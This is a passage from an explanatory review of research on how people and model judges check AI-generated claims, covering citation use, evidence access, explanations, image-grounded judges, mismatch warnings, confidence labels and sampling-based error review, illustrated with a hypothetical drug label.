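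People with passages accepted fewer of the combined answers than people with the full article, perhaps because they rejected what they couldn't confirm. People with the explanation accepted many more. Irons and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but the result is consistent with how the answers were built.

The parts of an answer may also come from different documents. *VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) uses a database of facts from more than 155,000 food science papers. It includes the facts that oat bran contains linoleic acid and that linoleic acid is associated with less high cholesterol. A model could combine these into a claim that oat bran helps with high cholesterol. Each source could support its own fact, but neither would show that eating oat bran has that effect. The reader needs to see both facts and the inference that connects them.

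### Citations that nobody opens

In the CSIRO experiment, the researchers excluded the results of participants who didn't open the help they were given. In ordinary use, many people never look at a citation, but its presence can still affect them.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which were shown with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got citations to relevant pages, which the researchers found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others got random pages from earlier participants' questions.

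The paper reports that people trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. People trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one.

Participants checked the citations on only 193 (9.8%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Hovering over a citation to see its web address counted as a check, even if the participant didn't read the page. Participants gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. Seeing an irrelevant address may have reduced their trust, but people who already doubted an answer may also have been more likely to check it. The researchers randomly assigned the citations but not the checking, so they can't separate these explanations. When participants checked random citations, they trusted the answers about as much as answers without citations (7.55 and 7.73).

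*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found similar behaviour with commercial chatbots. People hovered over or clicked references less than 25% of the time on every system tested. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. People were still satisfied with the answers.

### Evidence one click away

People may check more if the evidence is easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence* (January 2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues had 208 people use an AI fact-checker that judged claims true or false and was wrong half the time. Two evidence documents were one click away in the same window. For each of eight claims, participants chose to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

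Sixty-four percent of the participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three participants never opened any. People opened sources far more often than in the studies with links, though easy access may not be the only reason, since this was a paid fact-checking task with up to five minutes for each claim.

Participants still used 35.7% of the wrong verdicts, compared with 73.4% of the right ones, so opening a document is not enough to catch every error. They also couldn't see who had published the documents, and some treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. An interface should name the publisher and the date so that readers don't have to judge a source by the style of its text.

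The researchers also varied the explanation that came with the verdict. One group saw reasons for the verdict and used 39.5% of the wrong verdicts. Another saw reasons for the AI's uncertainty and used 32.1%, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score and used 35.5%. The differences weren't significant, so unlike in the CSIRO experiment, explanations didn't clearly increase over-acceptance.

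One likely reason is that these explanations quoted the documents and readers could compare the two, while the CSIRO participants had only the explanation. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also found that ChatGPT's explanations could mislead people. When the explanation was wrong, people judged claims correctly 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people who got retrieved passages on the same claims and 49% for people who got no evidence. When the explanation was right, they judged claims correctly 87% of the time, compared with 79% for people who got passages.

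In the fact-checking study, explanations discouraged people from opening the evidence. Among participants given no explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups given explanations.

### When the verifier is a model

Developers often use a model as the verifier because there are too many claims for people to check or because they use the verdicts in training. A model can also accept claims it should reject. If the evidence is an image, the model may approve a fluent description without checking it closely against the image.

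In October 2026, Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine models that judge written reasoning about images, in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*. Suppose a chart has a bar at 30, but the text says 40. A good judge should reject the text. The researchers then change the bar in the image to 40 and leave the text alone. A judge that relies on the image should now accept the text.

Their first score measures how often the verdict follows the image:

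response to edits = share of verdicts that change after this edit − share that change after a harmless edit

A judge that ignores the image scores 0, but a judge that uses the image can also score low if it fails to read the edited detail. To separate these cases, Khanbayov and Kurban ran a second test on the original image. They gave the judge a correct text and a copy with one visual error, and measured how often it scored the correct text higher, which they call the detection rate. A judge that can't see the image should have a detection rate of at most 50%.

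Under the researchers' assumptions, the two scores reveal how much more often the judge reads the detail correctly in the original image than in the edited one:

drop in correct readings = detection rate − response to edits − share of verdicts that change after a harmless edit

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, this averages 0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03 = 0.14 over four sets of images. On the two larger sets, the typical judge acted on only about half of the edits whose details it could otherwise read.

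The first score alone could lead a developer to reject a usable judge. On 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision scored 0 for its response to edits, suggesting that it ignored the images. But in the second test, it scored the correct text higher every time. The researchers found six such false alarms among 36 combinations of judge and image set.

A model can pass the second test without being a good verifier. GPT-4o had an average detection rate of 0.65, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.50, which a judge could reach without looking. Gemini 3.5 Flash did much better, and it was the only recent commercial model in the main test, so newer judges may generally be stronger. The errors were artificial, and one assumption behind the formula fails for yes-or-no details, which made up two of the four sets.

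Blanking the image is a less useful test than replacing it with the wrong one. The four commercial judges changed 77% of their verdicts when the image was blank, but only 57% when it was the wrong one. The judges seem to have reacted partly to the missing image, and that reaction is weak evidence of whether they read an image's contents.

Developers who want a model to check image regions should start with the detection test, because it uses the kind of unedited images the model will see in practice. For the Belderol packet, they could ask the judge to score two texts against the same photograph, one with a dose of 20 mg and the other with 40 mg. They shouldn't use the judge to approve doses if it can't reliably give the correct text the higher score.

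### What to show first

A reader who sees a model's verdict or explanation before the evidence may look for reasons to agree with the model. Lee and colleagues saw signs of this when five people used a chatbot that showed its answer beside tables of retrieved facts. Their own system, VArify, shows a summary of the evidence before the answer. When six people with experience in food science tried it, some inspected the evidence before looking at the answer. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether VArify helped them catch more errors.

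For an important claim, an interface could first show the doctor the question and the dosing section of the Belderol label. The doctor would work out the limit and then see the model's answer of 20 mg. This takes longer, so showing the claim beside the cited passage makes more sense for routine claims. In both cases, the interface should hide any explanation from a model until the reader has made a first judgement.

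Warnings about specific mismatches may be an exception. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (November 2026), Law, Li and colleagues asked three groups to rate claims about visits to an online shop from −3 (very inaccurate) to 3 (very accurate). One group of 30 people saw the steps of the analysis behind each claim, with any mismatch marked in red. A second group saw the computer code, and a third saw only the claims.

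| | Steps with mismatches marked | Code | Claim only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right claims | 2.79 | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| Wrong claims | −2.17 | 0.03 | 1.63 |

One wrong claim was that email brought in 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70. The analysis had not filtered for that age group, so the figure was for visitors of all ages. The missing filter is much easier to spot in the listed steps than in code.

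But the researchers marked every wrong claim and no correct ones, so the experiment mainly shows that people follow accurate warnings. A real checker makes mistakes, and people may treat an unmarked claim as safe. Warnings are therefore best suited to things a program can check exactly, such as a number that differs from the source or a quotation that isn't in it. The automated judges discussed earlier, which assess whether a source supports a claim, make too many mistakes for readers to trust a claim just because it has no warning.

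General confidence labels are less useful. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with various labels about confidence or sources. The labels had small effects on how people saw the answers, and these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. In interviews, people disagreed about what confidence meant. A confidence label can even lead people to skip the check it was supposed to prompt. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already verified the answer, and added, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

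### How much context to include

For a simple claim, the cited words and the paragraph around them give the verifier a good place to start. One click should open the full document at that place. The CSIRO results suggest that people can check simple facts from passages without losing much accuracy.

A claim with several parts needs a supporting passage for each part. If the model writes that Belderol requires a lower dose in kidney disease, interacts with diuretics and causes dizziness, the interface should show three passages, each next to the words it supports. If the model can't supply one of them, the interface should show the reader which part lacks a passage.

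More context won't help if the search never found the relevant source. Lee and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why spinach is good for gout. The system recognised gout but not spinach, and the only sign of this was that spinach was missing from a table. They found that people couldn't verify information that was in neither the search results nor their own knowledge. The interface should therefore show what the system searched for and which terms it failed to match.

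### Which claims to check

A reviewer who has passages to read can check about 36 claims in 20 minutes at the CSIRO speed. They should start with the claims that would do the most harm if wrong, such as doses, and those that an automated check has flagged. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) used a model as the reviewer and found that trusting the drafts too much saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but caused 135 minutes of later work. That calculation assumed each missed error added 600 minutes of work. Checking less would have saved time overall only if each missed error added less than about 95 minutes.

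The reviewer should also check a random sample of the claims that look safe. Otherwise, nobody will learn how many errors the automated check misses. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent claims is (1 − *q*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*q*, so the reviewer needs roughly 300 claims without an error to be reasonably sure the rate is below 1%. Checking them at 33 seconds each takes 2 hours and 45 minutes. If the reviewer checks only 140 and finds no errors, the rate could still be as high as 2.1%.

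This calculation assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If they miss 19% of errors, as people shown passages did in the CSIRO experiment, finding no errors in 140 claims is compatible with an error rate of up to 2.6%. If they miss 60%, as those shown explanations did, the limit rises to 5.2%. Claims from the same report may also share a mistake, so the sample should come from many reports.

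Reviewers can estimate their own miss rate by having a colleague add known errors to the sample. *Counting the Bandages* warns that planted errors can be easier to find than real ones. People also tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and the 30% error rate in the CSIRO experiment is much higher than many reviewers will face. The planted errors should therefore be subtle and infrequent. For Belderol, a dose copied correctly from the wrong kidney category would be a better test than a dose that appears nowhere on the label.
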